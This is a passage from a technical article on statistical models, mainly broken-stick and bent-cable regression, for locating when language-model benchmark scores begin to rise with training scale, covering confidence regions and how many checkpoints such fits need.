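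They wanted to predict $E$ using only models that were still close to guessing. To do this, they finetuned the models, which means training them further, on varying numbers of examples of the task. Finetuning moved the corner towards weaker models, and more examples moved it further. They modelled the corner after finetuning on $D$ examples as $E(D) = k\log(D)^{\alpha} + C$. They fitted this curve and the broken stick together, then extrapolated to the few examples that a prompt contains.

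The researchers tried nearly four million combinations of parameter values on a grid, then used the 100,000 best as starting points for a standard optimizer. The data came from checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model. To get the true $E$, they fitted the same broken stick to the prompted scores of all the checkpoints, including those of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. On four benchmarks, the predictions differed from that value by 0.003 to 0.064 nats (the unit of the loss), within the 0.1 nats they had set as the criterion for success.

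The intervals did less well. Snell and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from a probability distribution over the parameters and reported the range between the 5th and 95th percentiles. For comparison, they refitted the model to 1,000 resampled versions of the data.

| Benchmark | True $E$ (nats) | 90% interval, sampled parameters | 90% interval, resampled data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1.984 | 1.813–2.003 | 1.978–2.036 |
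| MMLU | 1.814 | 1.825–1.869 | 1.818–1.871 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.827 | 1.781–1.843 | 1.723–1.863 |
| CoLA | 1.833 | 1.712–1.804 | 1.738–1.798 |

Both methods' intervals miss the true value on MMLU and CoLA. If coverage were 90% and the benchmarks were independent, two or more misses out of four would happen about 5% of the time. Four cases are too few to tell whether coverage is below 90%, and the "true" values are themselves estimates, whose errors could explain a near miss like the one on MMLU.

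There are also reasons to expect intervals that are too narrow. Both methods treat every result as independent, although many results share a checkpoint and all the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints come from one run. The width of the sampled distribution also depends on a temperature setting, which acts as the error variance. Sampling was very unstable without tuning, so the researchers tried seven temperatures and kept the highest at which the distribution still centred on the best fit. This stabilised the sampling, but it didn't base the interval's width on the actual noise in the scores.

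A worse problem is that the interval can miss the right location when data is left out. When Snell and colleagues fitted CommonsenseQA with only the last five of its nine checkpoints, the prediction error rose from 0.003 to 1.165 nats. The 90% range for the error ran from 1.070 to 1.728 nats, so every location in the range was more than a nat from the right one.

Their most ambitious prediction was for APPS, a difficult programming benchmark on which all the LLaMA 2 models they tested scored close to zero. They predicted that emergence would most likely occur at about 325 billion parameters. The 90% interval was 244 to 509 billion when they sampled the regression parameters and 225 to 830 billion when they resampled the data. The losses corresponding to the two upper limits differ by only 0.04 nats.

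### A break in the growth of capabilities

A broken stick can also describe the progress of the whole field. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, then fitted a broken stick to the leading models' numbers against release date. The corner fell in April 2024, where the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 capability units per year. That is a factor of 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 that the paper required for a detection.

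Ho and colleagues also tested how often the procedure finds an acceleration in artificial data that contain none. The false positive rate averaged 38% and ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation period. They therefore recommend the method only for flagging possible accelerations that need further investigation.

Some other evidence points to faster growth in 2024. Ho and colleagues cite a study of the length of tasks that models can complete, which found a possible change in doubling time from seven months to four. This supports an acceleration, but not a sudden one in April. The April date comes without a margin of error, and it is several months earlier than the reasoning models that the researchers credit with much of the recent progress. Their main analysis covers models from 2023 to the GPT-5 generation of late 2025, so April 2024 is not far from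 the middle of the data. A broken stick fitted to a steadily accelerating trend would have had its corner in about the same place.

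## A gradual transition: the bent cable model

The bent cable rounds off the corner of the broken stick with a quadratic curve. The researcher estimates the width of that curve along with the model's other parameters, so the fitted change can be abrupt or gradual.

### From numerical device to model

Statisticians first smoothed the corner to make the model easier to fit. Fitting programs usually use the derivatives of the sum of squared errors to reduce it, and the broken stick's derivatives have jumps. According to *A family of smooth piecewise-linear models with probabilistic interpretations* (Ferreira and Zocchi, 2020), one of the first smooth versions came from Bacon and Watts, who used the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function, to switch from one line to the other. Their curve has to pass through the point where the lines cross, which makes it bulge. With the lines of the 40-checkpoint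 example and a smoothing constant of 0.5 decades, the predicted score would fall from 25% to 23.6% at about 48 billion tokens before rising.

Tishler and Zang (1981), in *A Maximum Likelihood Method for Piecewise Regression Models*, replaced the function $\max(0, z)$ with a smooth approximation so that their program could use exact derivatives. They suggested rounding the corner with a quadratic curve over a small interval, but only as a numerical device for fitting piecewise models. Chiu and colleagues treated the rounded version as a model in its own right, which they called the bent cable. They estimated the width of the bend from the data because it indicates how gradual the change was.

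As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a bent cable fit to a language model's benchmark scores. The closest models are the broken sticks of Snell and colleagues and the three-line fits of Aoyama and colleagues, which all have sharp corners. The numbers below therefore come from the 40-checkpoint example, with a bend in place of the corner.

### The formula

The full bent cable has five parameters:

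$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2\, q(x)$$

$$q(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x < \tau - \gamma \\[4pt] \dfrac{(x - \tau + \gamma)^2}{4\gamma} & \text{if } \tau - \gamma \le x \le \tau + \gamma \\[8pt] x - \tau & \text{if } x > \tau + \gamma \end{cases}$$

As with the broken stick, the slope is $\beta_1$ at first and $\beta_1 + \beta_2$ at the end. The slope now starts changing at the onset, $\tau - \gamma$, and stops changing at $\tau + \gamma$. When $\gamma$ is zero, the middle case disappears and $q(x)$ is $\max(0, x - \tau)$.

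The formula for the quadratic $q$ follows from requiring the curve to have no jumps or corners. At the onset, $q$ must have value 0 and slope 0 to match the flat piece before it, so it must have the form $a(x - \tau + \gamma)^2$. At the other end of the bend, the line $x - \tau$ has value $\gamma$ and slope 1. Matching the value requires $a(2\gamma)^2 = \gamma$, and matching the slope requires $2a(2\gamma) = 1$. Both equations give $a = 1/(4\gamma)$.

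A quadratic can satisfy both conditions only if the bend extends equally far on either side of $\tau$, so it can't produce a lopsided bend. Ferreira and Zocchi describe a generalised cable by Khan and Kar that can, because it raises the bracket to a power $k$ instead of squaring it. Its bend reaches $k - 1$ times as far before $\tau$ as after it.

In the running example, the score starts at a chance level of 25% and eventually rises by 20 points per decade. The two lines cross at 100 billion tokens. With $\gamma = 0.5$ decades, the bend runs from about 32 billion to 316 billion tokens.

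| Training tokens (billion) | Bent cable | Broken stick | Slope of the cable (points per decade) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 56 | 25.6% | 25.0% | 5 |
| 100 | 27.5% | 25.0% | 10 |
| 178 | 30.6% | 30.0% | 15 |
| 316 | 35.0% | 35.0% | 20 |

Outside the bend, the two curves are identical. Inside it, where half of the 40 checkpoints lie, the cable is higher. The gap is largest at $\tau$, where it equals $\beta_2\gamma/4$, or 2.5 points. The average gap over the bend is a third of that, about 0.8 points, which is less than the standard deviation of a single score.

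A benchmark score can bend gradually even if the model learns each skill abruptly. Ferreira and Zocchi prove that averaging many broken sticks whose corners are spread evenly between $\tau - \gamma$ and $\tau + \gamma$ gives a bent cable. The slope of the average at $x$ depends on the share of corners below $x$, which grows linearly across that interval. A benchmark that mixes many kinds of question could therefore produce the curve in the table even if the score on each kind turned upwards abruptly, at its own point between 32 and 316 billion tokens.

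### Fitting and the profile deviance surface

The grid search for the broken stick works here too, because the model is linear in the three $\beta$s once $\tau$ and $\gamma$ are fixed. The grid now has a second dimension for $\gamma$, so 140 values of $\tau$ and 60 of $\gamma$ require 8,400 small regressions, which is still quick.

The grid also shows which other bends fit the data almost as well. Let $SSE(\tau, \gamma)$ be the sum of squared errors of the best fit with that pair of values, and $SSE_{min}$ the smallest sum for any pair. For normally distributed errors, the profile deviance is

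$$D(\tau, \gamma) = n \ln \frac{SSE(\tau, \gamma)}{SSE_{min}}$$

Over the grid, $D$ is zero at the best fit and rises as the fit gets worse. The pairs of $\tau$ and $\gamma$ with $D$ below 5.99 make up an approximate 95% confidence region. The cut-off is 5.99 because a chi-squared variable with two degrees of freedom, one for each parameter, exceeds that value 5% of the time. With 40 checkpoints, the region contains every bend whose squared error is no more than 16% above the minimum. For small samples, Chiu and colleagues suggest a slightly higher cut-off based on the F distribution, which would be about 6.5 here.

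A researcher who wants more precise estimates than the grid provides can pass its best point to an optimizer. Chiu calls the bent cable "a notoriously irregular estimation problem" in *Bent-Cable Regression for Independent and Autoregressive Data*, the manual page for her R package bentcableAR. The surface often has several low points, and an optimizer can end up in different ones from almost the same start. She recommends plotting the surface, zooming in on the best region and trying several starting values. Sonderegger uses only the exhaustive search in another R function, documented in *Fits a bent-cable model to the given data*, because the likelihood often has a very flat ridge instead of a definite peak.

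One such ridge is easy to explain. If training stops before the bend ends, the data contain only the first line and part of the quadratic, and the curve after the onset is

$$\beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \frac{\beta_2}{4\gamma}\,\big(x - (\tau - \gamma)\big)^2$$

Doubling both $\beta_2$ and $\gamma$ while keeping $\tau - \gamma$ constant leaves this curve unchanged. We can then estimate the onset from the data, but not the centre, the width or the final slope. This happens whenever a developer examines a run whose score has only just started to climb. If the bend also began before the first checkpoint, all the scores lie on a single quadratic and we cannot estimate the onset either.

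### What the theory requires

Chiu and colleagues proved that in large samples the estimates approach the true values and follow a normal distribution, and that the deviance follows the chi-squared distribution used for the cut-off. Their proof requires independent errors with equal variance. Benchmark scores don't quite have equal variance, because the sampling error of a score is about 15% larger at 45% accuracy than at 25%.

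The checkpoints must also be well placed, with some inside the bend and two separate groups on each straight line. One can think of this as five well-placed points for five parameters, since two points determine a line. A run whose first saved checkpoint comes after the onset fails this condition however many checkpoints follow. Five separately trained models at well-placed points would determine the curve but leave no extra data for estimating the size of the errors. The proof also requires that no checkpoints lie exactly at the ends of the bend or pile up next to them, and that no extreme values of $x$ dominate the fit.

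Finally, $\gamma$ must be greater than zero. If the true curve has a corner ($\gamma = 0$), no checkpoint can lie inside the bend, and the estimate of $\gamma$ can only err upward because it can't be negative. Chiu and colleagues cite their earlier proof, in *Bent-cable asymptotics when the bend is missing* (Chiu, Lockhart and Routledge, 2002), that the estimates then converge no faster than $n^{-1/3}$. At that rate, halving the error takes at least eight times as many checkpoints, instead of the usual four times.

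A rough calculation suggests where the cube root comes from. If a cable and a broken stick share the same two lines, the squared gap between them, added up over evenly spaced checkpoints, is approximately

$$m\,\beta_2^2\,\frac{\gamma^3}{40}$$

where $m$ is the number of checkpoints per decade. The data can reveal a bend only if this sum is large compared with the error variance, so the narrowest visible bend shrinks with the cube root of the number of checkpoints. In the example, the sum is about 24 times the error variance for $\gamma = 0.5$, but only 0.2 times for $\gamma = 0.1$.

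Fitting a broken stick from the outset avoids the slow convergence but assumes that the change was abrupt. Bayesian fitting is another option. *Therapeutic hypothermia* (2012), a study of body temperature in rats, fitted a model in which some animals have an abrupt transition and others a gradual one, and its intervals don't depend on the large-sample theory. The same approach could suit a set of training runs if some changed abruptly and others gradually.

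### The critical time point

Chiu's package also reports a critical time point, with a confidence interval, as the location of the change. Chiu, in *Confidence Interval for CTP of AR(p) Bent Cable*, defines it as the only point at which the slope of the cable changes sign. The slope inside the bend is $\beta_1 + \beta_2 (x - \tau + \gamma)/(2\gamma)$, and setting this to zero gives

$$x_{crit} = \tau - \gamma - \frac{2\gamma\beta_1}{\beta_2}$$

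The critical time point is a natural thing to estimate when a quantity rises and then falls, or the reverse. The package implements a version of the bent cable that Chiu and Lockhart (2010) developed for autocorrelated data in *Bent-cable regression with autoregressive noise*. Measurements of atmospheric concentrations motivated their work. If a concentration rises and then falls, the critical time point is its peak.

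A benchmark score that stays at chance and then rises has no such point, because its slope goes from zero to positive. If $\beta_1$ is exactly zero, the formula returns the onset, but the slope is also zero everywhere before it. If the first line rises slightly, the formula gives a point before the onset, where the formula does not apply.

When the true slope of the first line is zero, noise makes the estimated slope negative about half the time, and the fitted cable may then have a critical time point that is only a product of the noise. With an estimated first slope of −1 point per decade and a final slope of 20, that point would lie at 35 billion tokens, just after the onset. The package returns an error when the slope doesn't change sign, or barely does. Chiu advises people whose data are not a time series to use confidence regions for $\tau$ and $\gamma$ instead.

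### An interval for the onset

For a score that only rises, the onset $\tau - \gamma$ is a better target. Its estimate is simply $\hat\tau - \hat\gamma$, and the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau - \hat\gamma) = \mathrm{Var}(\hat\tau) + \mathrm{Var}(\hat\gamma) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\tau, \hat\gamma)$$

The three terms come from the covariance matrix of the five estimates, which most nonlinear regression programs return with the fit. It can also be calculated by hand as the error variance times the inverse of a five-by-five matrix. Each entry of that five-by-five matrix is the product of the derivatives of $f$ with respect to the row's parameter and the column's parameter, summed over all the checkpoints.

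In the 40-checkpoint example with $\gamma = 0.5$, the results depend heavily on whether the researcher estimates the first line or fixes it at the chance level. Standard errors are in decades.

| | First line estimated | First line fixed at 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the centre $\tau$ | 0.080 | 0.060 |
| Standard error of the half-width $\gamma$ | 0.154 | 0.111 |
| Correlation between the two estimates | 0 | 0.82 |
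| Standard error of the onset | 0.174 | 0.071 |
| 95% interval for the onset (billion tokens) | 14–69 | 23–43 |

With the first line estimated, the interval for the onset covers a factor of nearly five in training tokens. The centre is harder to locate here than the corner of the broken stick, because the bend takes up half the range and leaves only short straight pieces on either side. The corner had a standard error of 0.032 decades with the same number of checkpoints and the same noise. The estimates of $\gamma$ and $\tau$ are uncorrelated because the bend lies exactly in the middle of the range, so knowing $\gamma$ would not narrow the interval for $\tau$.

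Fixing the first line makes the errors in the bend's centre and width strongly correlated. A bend with a later centre and a greater width starts in nearly the same place, so the two errors largely cancel in the onset. Ignoring their covariance would give an onset interval of 18 to 56 billion tokens instead of 23 to 43 billion. The errors add up at the end of the bend, where the interval runs from about 150 to 660 billion tokens.

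The narrower interval is reliable only if the model is guessing before the bend. If the score before the bend is really 26% rather than 25%, perhaps because the model has learned which answer letter is most common, the fit can compensate for the extra point by starting the bend too early.

Even the wider interval relies too heavily on the theory, because only four checkpoints come before its lower end. We can check it with the profile deviance. For each candidate onset, we find the smallest $D$ among all pairs with that value of $\tau - \gamma$, and keep the onset if this $D$ is below 3.84, the chi-squared cut-off for a single quantity. The resulting interval need not be symmetrical. In simulations by Chiu and colleagues, regions based on the deviance also came slightly closer to their nominal coverage than regions based on the covariance matrix.

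The model can also be written with the onset as a parameter. *A comparison of mixed-models for the analysis of non-linear longitudinal data* (2024), a study of cognitive decline in old age, does this in one of its models, for a bend made from a cubic polynomial. Rewriting the bent cable with $\tau - \gamma$ as a parameter in place of $\tau$ wouldn't change the fitted curve, but the program would then report a standard error for the onset directly.

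The onset depends on the assumed shape of the bend. *Population-average trajectories and slopes in smooth random changepoint mixed models* (2026) models the change in slope with a cumulative normal curve, $\Phi(\kappa(x - \tau))$, where a larger $\kappa$ means a sharper transition. The fitted curve approaches both straight lines but never joins them, so it has no onset. For such models, Ferreira and Zocchi recommend choosing percentiles in advance, such as the points where 2.5% and 97.5% of the change in slope has occurred.

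In the example, if $\kappa$ is about 3.2, a normal curve takes the slope from 10% to 90% of its change over the same distance as the bent cable. The normal curve's 2.5% point is then at 24 billion tokens, while the cable's onset is at 32 billion, even though the two curves would be very hard to tell apart in a plot.

### Scores with a ceiling

The second line of a bent cable rises forever, but accuracy can't exceed 100%, and many benchmarks level off earlier because some of their questions are faulty. A cable fitted to scores that have started to level off will have its second line too shallow, and this shifts the bend. Leaving out the later checkpoints avoids the problem, at the price of an arbitrary decision about where to cut. Adding a second bend is more principled:

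$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x + \beta_2\, q(x; \tau_1, \gamma_1) + \beta_3\, q(x; \tau_2, \gamma_2)$$

If the score is flat at both ends, $\beta_1$ is zero and $\beta_3$ equals $-\beta_2$, which leaves six parameters. Estimating them requires enough checkpoints in both bends and on all three lines.

Transforming the score is of limited help. The usual transformation for accuracies is the log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. If $p$ is the score rescaled so that chance is 0 and the ceiling is 1, noise will push about half of the early scores below zero, where the log-odds are undefined. A more serious problem is that the log-odds turn an S-shaped logistic curve into a straight line, which removes the bend the researcher wanted to locate even though the model's learning hasn't changed.

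### Logistic curves and broken power laws

Researchers who fit whole scaling curves mostly use a logistic curve in the logarithm of compute. Ho and colleagues explain this choice by describing a shape close to the double bend. They say a score is roughly linear in capability unless the benchmark is too easy or too hard, and the transitions at both ends are probably smooth. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) uses a curve of this type to model the benchmark performance attainable with a given pretraining budget.

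Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, fitted the four-parameter version to successive evaluations of single runs. They trained models on maths problems with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and every 100 steps they measured the pass rate $R$ on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{mid}/C)^B}$$

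Here $C$ is compute, $R_0$ the starting level, $A$ the ceiling, $B$ the steepness and $C_{mid}$ the compute at which the model has made half its total gain. They found this curve more robust and stable than a power law. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of one run closely predicted the next 50,000.

The logistic curve is less suited to finding where the rise began than to forecasting the later part of a run. It has no onset, so a researcher has to choose a level to treat as one. For instance, the curve has made 10% of its gain at $C_{mid} \cdot 9^{-1/B}$, which is a third of $C_{mid}$ when $B$ is 2. The same $B$ also determines how quickly the curve levels off, so scores near the ceiling affect the estimate of where the rise started. A cable with two bends uses separate parameters for the onset and the leveling off. Khatri and colleagues also left out roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours of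 each run to get stable fits, and on a curve that starts flat, that part might contain the onset.

A logistic fit also needs data near the ceiling. In the 40-checkpoint example, the score is still rising in a straight line at the last checkpoint, so $A$ and $C_{mid}$ would have to be extrapolated. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both a logistic curve and a straight line in log compute to the scores from its reinforcement learning runs, and both fit well over the observed range.

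Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a more flexible family. With a single break and a flat start at chance, their formula is

$$y = a + b\left(1 + (x/d)^{1/f}\right)^{-cf}$$

where $x$ is the number of tokens or another measure of scale, not its logarithm. The score starts at $a + b$, which is the chance level, and approaches the ceiling $a$. The break is at $d$, $c$ sets how fast the score approaches the ceiling after it, and $f$ plays the part of $\gamma$, with smaller values giving a sharper break. When $cf = 1$, the formula reduces to the logistic curve of Khatri and colleagues.

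Both this formula and the bent cable have five parameters and include an abrupt break as a limiting case. The cable joins lines that are straight in the score itself, whereas the broken power law joins lines that are approximately straight in the logarithm of the distance to the ceiling. This difference may hardly matter over a limited range. For example, with a sharp break at 100 billion tokens, a chance level of 25%, a ceiling of 100% and an initial slope of 20 points per decade, the power law reaches 42.6% at 1 trillion tokens and the broken stick reaches 45%. But when $f$ is greater than zero, the power law, like the logistic curve, has no definite onset.

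Caballero and colleagues judged their formula by how well it extrapolated compared with four earlier formulas. It did best on 75% of the language tasks and 69% of the image classification tasks. This is good evidence that the formula is useful for forecasting, but a curve can extrapolate well even when the location of its break is uncertain. Caballero and colleagues also point out that with enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit alone doesn't show that a break is real.

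The newest rival does have an explicit starting point. Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, wanted to forecast accuracy on benchmarks where small models score close to zero. They made the questions easier by a controlled amount, for example by showing the model part of a worked solution, and fitted one curve to all the scores. Without hints, it is

$$\max\left(F,\; L + (A - L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_3)\right)$$

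where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $C$ the logarithm of training compute or model size. The score is flat at the floor $F$ until an emergence point, where it turns a sharp corner onto a logistic curve with lower limit $L$ and upper limit $A$. Using models trained with at most $10^{20}$ floating-point operations, the researchers predicted the score of a model trained with $10^{23}$ on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard scaling law fitted to the same small models came out 13 points too low.

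The emergence point may be far less certain than such a forecast. It is where the logistic curve rises above the floor $F$. If $F$ is only slightly above $L$, the curve is nearly flat there, so a small change in the floor can move the emergence point a long way. For example, if $A - L$ is close to 1 and $\beta_1$ is 2 per decade, lowering the floor from 1 point above $L$ to 0.1 points above it moves the emergence point to about one fourteenth of the compute, but changes every predicted score by less than one point.

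## Whether data can tell a bend from a break

A bent cable with γ = 0 is a broken stick, so the confidence region for τ and γ can also be used to test whether the change is abrupt. If the 95% region contains no pair with γ = 0, the data rule out a sharp break at that level. Chiu and colleagues applied this test to four data sets from problems where researchers usually fit a broken stick, and only one of the four ruled out a sharp break.

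### Four data sets

| Data | Observations | Best fit | Sharp breaks that fit about as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sockeye salmon returning to Rivers Inlet, 1980–2000 | 21 | Bend from 1986 to 1998 | 1993 |
| Heights of parents and children | 934 | Corner at 70.2 inches | 71.5 inches |
| A runner's carbon dioxide output against oxygen uptake | 28 | Bend from 3,353 to 3,721 | Anywhere from 3,450 to 3,600 |
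| Height of a band of water against flow rate (logarithms) | 29 | Bend from −0.373 to 0.484 | None |

The salmon population collapsed in the 1990s, but biologists were unsure when the decline began and how sudden it was. In *Bent-Cable Regression for Independent Data or Autoregressive Time Series*, the manual for her R package, Chiu (2022) gives a sum of squared errors of 8.68 for the best bend and 8.85 for the best corner. With 21 observations, the deviance differs by only 0.4, far below the cut-off of 5.99. A single quadratic across the whole record is also consistent with the data. So the decline may have accelerated steadily for most of two decades or begun abruptly in 1993.

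Francis Galton collected the heights in the 19th century, and later statisticians disagreed about whether they contain a bend. When Chiu and colleagues predicted the parents' average height from the child's, a straight line had a deviance of about 7, enough to reject it. But the deviances for the two corners in the table and for a bend 2.3 inches wide differed by less than 0.5, so the data show that the slope changes but not whether it changes abruptly or gradually. In the reverse regression, even a straight line was acceptable. Individual heights vary so much that a sample of 934 is not enough to distinguish these shapes.

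Physiologists have long disputed whether the body crosses an abrupt "anaerobic threshold" as exercise gets harder. The runner's data slightly favour a gradual bend over a sharp break, but a range of sharp breaks remains possible.

The water data come from a physics experiment and have very little scatter. Chiu's manual gives a sum of squared errors of 0.005, so the typical error is about 0.014. Her starting value for the change in slope is about 0.7. If that is close to the true change, the largest gap between the cable and a broken stick with the same lines is about five times the typical error. The confidence region excludes every corner even at a level above 98%.

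Data can rule out a corner without determining the shape of the bend. In data with a gradual transition, Ferreira and Zocchi found that all the symmetrical bends they tried fit well.

Longer series don't always show whether a transition is a bend or a break either. Reynolds and Chiu (2010), in *Understanding thermoregulatory transitions during haemorrhage by piecewise regression*, fitted both models to the body temperatures of 38 rats that were losing blood, with 127 to 246 readings per rat. They could estimate a transition for 23 of the rats, but the other 15 had temperatures too irregular for either model. The bent cable fitted better for nine of the 23. The two models' estimates of the transition time differed by up to four minutes, in records that lasted 32 to 62 minutes.

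### Ridges and plateaus

The four data sets differ most clearly in their profile deviance surfaces. Turned upside down, so that the best fit is the highest point, the surface for the water data is a smooth dome. The fit gets steadily worse in every direction from the top, so all the plausible bends lie in a small region around the best-fitting pair of parameter values.

The runner's surface has a ridge, a line of pairs $(\tau, \gamma)$ that fit almost equally well. It follows $\tau - \gamma = 3{,}350$ for τ from 3,500 upwards. The pairs (3,500, 150) and (3,600, 250) both lie on it. Both bends start at 3,350, but the first ends at 3,650 and the second at 3,850. As in a training run that stops too early, the data determine the onset of a gradual change fairly well but constrain its end only weakly.

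For the salmon, the near-equal fits form a plateau that contains roughly all the bends that begin by 1986 and end in 1998 or later. These bends leave so few years on either side that the straight lines can adjust to almost any such bend.

An optimizer still returns a single best pair for such a surface, usually with standard errors, but these are calculated by fitting a dome at that point, which doesn't match the surface's actual shape. Toms and Lesperance (2003), in *Piecewise regression*, compared a broken stick with three smooth models, including the bent cable, for estimating the width of edge effects in plant communities. Like Chiu, they advise examining the likelihood surface carefully. For large samples, they also recommend intervals from an inverted F test, which contain every value the test does not reject, and for smaller samples, cautious use of resampling.

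### Simulations with a known answer

Chiu and colleagues also simulated data, so that they knew the true shape. They began with favourable conditions similar to the water experiment, with 31 observations, a wide bend and very little scatter. They generated 5,000 data sets for each of three error distributions, and every surface was a smooth dome. The nominal 95% regions based on the deviance contained the true pair at most 93.94% of the time, and those based on the covariance matrix at most 93.42%. Using the chi-squared cut-off instead of the F cut-off lowered the coverage of the deviance regions to about 92%. The regions are therefore slightly too small even when conditions suit the theory.

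They then ran 100 simulations for each of four harder cases:

| True shape | Scatter | Ridge or plateau | Best fit has the right shape | Sharp break ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bend | As in the salmon data | 83 | 76 | 10 |
| Corner | As in the salmon data | 65 | 47 | 3 |
| Corner at an observation | As in the water data | 0 | 67 | 1 |
| Corner between observations | As in the water data | 0 | 52 | 0 |

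With ordinary scatter in the data, most surfaces had ridges or plateaus whether the true curve had a bend or a break. When it had a bend, the test missed it in 90 of 100 cases.

In the last two rows, the best fit to a true corner had a bend in a third to a half of the simulations, even with hardly any scatter. A confidence region that contains a corner will usually also contain very narrow bends. Data can therefore rule out a break but cannot prove one. They can only show that any bend is narrower than some limit.

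### How many checkpoints a bend needs

In the 40-checkpoint example, the bend runs from 32 to 316 billion tokens, and the largest gap between the cable and the broken stick is 2.5 points, or 2.5 times the typical error of a score. The largest gap is about 5 times the typical error for the water data and 1.2 times for the simulated salmon data with a bend.

The 2.5-point gap is too large an estimate of the difference, because it comes from two curves with the same straight lines. A researcher who fits a broken stick to these scores gets different lines. The first rises by 1.9 points per decade, and the slope of the second falls from 20 to 18.1 points per decade. The corner stays at 100 billion tokens, but the largest gap shrinks to 1.1 points. The sum of the squared gaps over the checkpoints falls from 24 times the error variance to about 6 times.

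This sum determines how often the test succeeds. The deviance of the best broken stick behaves roughly like the square of a normal variable with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.5. The deviance exceeds the cut-off of 5.99 when that variable exceeds about 2.4, which happens a little more than half the time. For the simulated salmon data with a bend, the same calculation gives 9%, close to the 10 cases in 100 that Chiu and colleagues found.

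A 90% chance of ruling out a break requires a sum of about 14 times the error variance. The next table shows how many checkpoints that takes if they are spread evenly over the same two decades of training. One column uses the example's error of 1 point, and the other uses 0.4 points. Heineman and colleagues measured a range of 1.7 points over 30 checkpoints, which would imply the smaller error if the errors were independent.

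| Bend (billion tokens) | Checkpoints needed, error of 1 point | Checkpoints needed, error of 0.4 points |
|---|---|---|
| 32 to 316 | 90, with 45 in the bend | 16, with 8 in the bend |
| 56 to 178 | 330, with 80 in the bend | 54, with 13 in the bend |
| 79 to 126 | 3,500, with 350 in the bend | 560, with 56 in the bend |

If the scores are precise, an ordinary training run has enough checkpoints to distinguish a wide bend from a break. A narrow bend requires too many, since halving the width multiplies the required number of checkpoints by about 3.5 to 6. All the required numbers would be roughly four times as large if the score rose by 10 points per decade instead of 20. They also assume independent errors.

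### Five to eight model sizes

Curves drawn across model sizes rarely have that many points. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, many of which did not state how many data points went into each fit. The others used between 4 and several hundred, mostly fewer than 50. Heineman and colleagues used models of seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, to compare training data sets.

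Fitting a bent cable requires two points on each straight line and one inside the bend, so even eight well-placed models leave only three spare observations for estimating the error. With the usual F cut-off, the confidence region then includes every bend whose sum of squared errors is up to about seven times the minimum, so it will rarely exclude anything of interest. With 40 checkpoints, the limit is about 1.2 times the minimum.

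The researcher also has to choose the model sizes before knowing where the bend is. Suppose seven models double in size at each step and the bend covers a tenfold range of sizes, centred on the fourth model. Two models lie before the bend, three inside it and two after it, which just meets the requirement. If the bend is actually centred on a size 30% larger, only one model lies after it, and the final slope is undetermined.

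Caballero and colleagues fitted their broken power law to only seven sizes of GPT-3 and accurately predicted the largest model's score on some tasks. They report that on many other tasks, results vary so much between seeds that a forecast needs considerably more than seven points.

Points before the bend are also a poor substitute for points beyond it. Caballero and colleagues trained small models on four-digit addition with training sets of different sizes, averaging each point over more than 1,000 seeds. The break came at about 415 training examples, but they could extrapolate the curve only after including points up to at least 720. In a noiseless simulation, they still needed points up to 415. So if every model scores near chance, we can't predict where the bend will come, however precisely we measure each one.

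### The case for the simpler model

When both models fit, researchers usually report the one with fewer parameters, which is a reasonable argument for the broken stick. If the first line is fixed at chance, only the corner and the slope of the second line remain to be estimated, and eight model sizes are enough to estimate two parameters. The broken stick also gives a single number that other researchers can use. Aoyama and colleagues needed one emergence point per model before they could look for a law across 35 models, and a plateau for each would have been much harder to work with.

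Chiu and colleagues reply that a corner leads people to look for one sudden cause. If the salmon decline has a corner in 1993, a resource manager will look for an event around that year and may choose the wrong conservation measures. A bend from 1986 to 1998 suggests several causes spread over years, or one that acted continuously. They would treat the phases on either side of a fitted corner as "partitions of convenience". Similarly, if the corner in a training run's scores falls near the point where developers changed the data mix, the new data will seem to be the cause, although the score may have begun to rise long before.

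They object only to how the corner is interpreted, so it can still be used as a summary. I think a broken stick is acceptable for comparing runs or making forecasts, as long as the researcher also reports how wide a bend the data allow. Explaining why the score rose when it did requires more than the fit.

For salmon, Chiu and colleagues suggest looking for evidence outside the curve, such as a sudden change in the number of predators. Language models offer better opportunities to find such evidence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends measuring a single capability at every checkpoint, to reveal abrupt changes that an aggregate score hides. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* found sharp rises even in the probability of the correct token, a continuous measure. It also cites experiments in which the loss plateaued until the model learned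 the right attention pattern, and in which researchers made the transition happen earlier by intervening on that pattern. Such an intervention is much stronger evidence of a sudden cause than a corner in a benchmark curve.

Pooling several runs can help tell a bend from a break, but not if the model assumes that all the runs changed in the same way. *Therapeutic hypothermia* warns that this assumption can make the fitted change too gradual for an abrupt series, or too abrupt for a gradual one.

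### Statements that survive a ridge

A ridge makes the best pair uninformative, but some statements hold for every pair on it. To find them, a researcher can calculate the onset and end of the bend for every pair in the confidence region, then take the latest onset, $x$, and the earliest end, $y$. The researcher can then conclude that the bend had begun by $x$ and ended no earlier than $y$.

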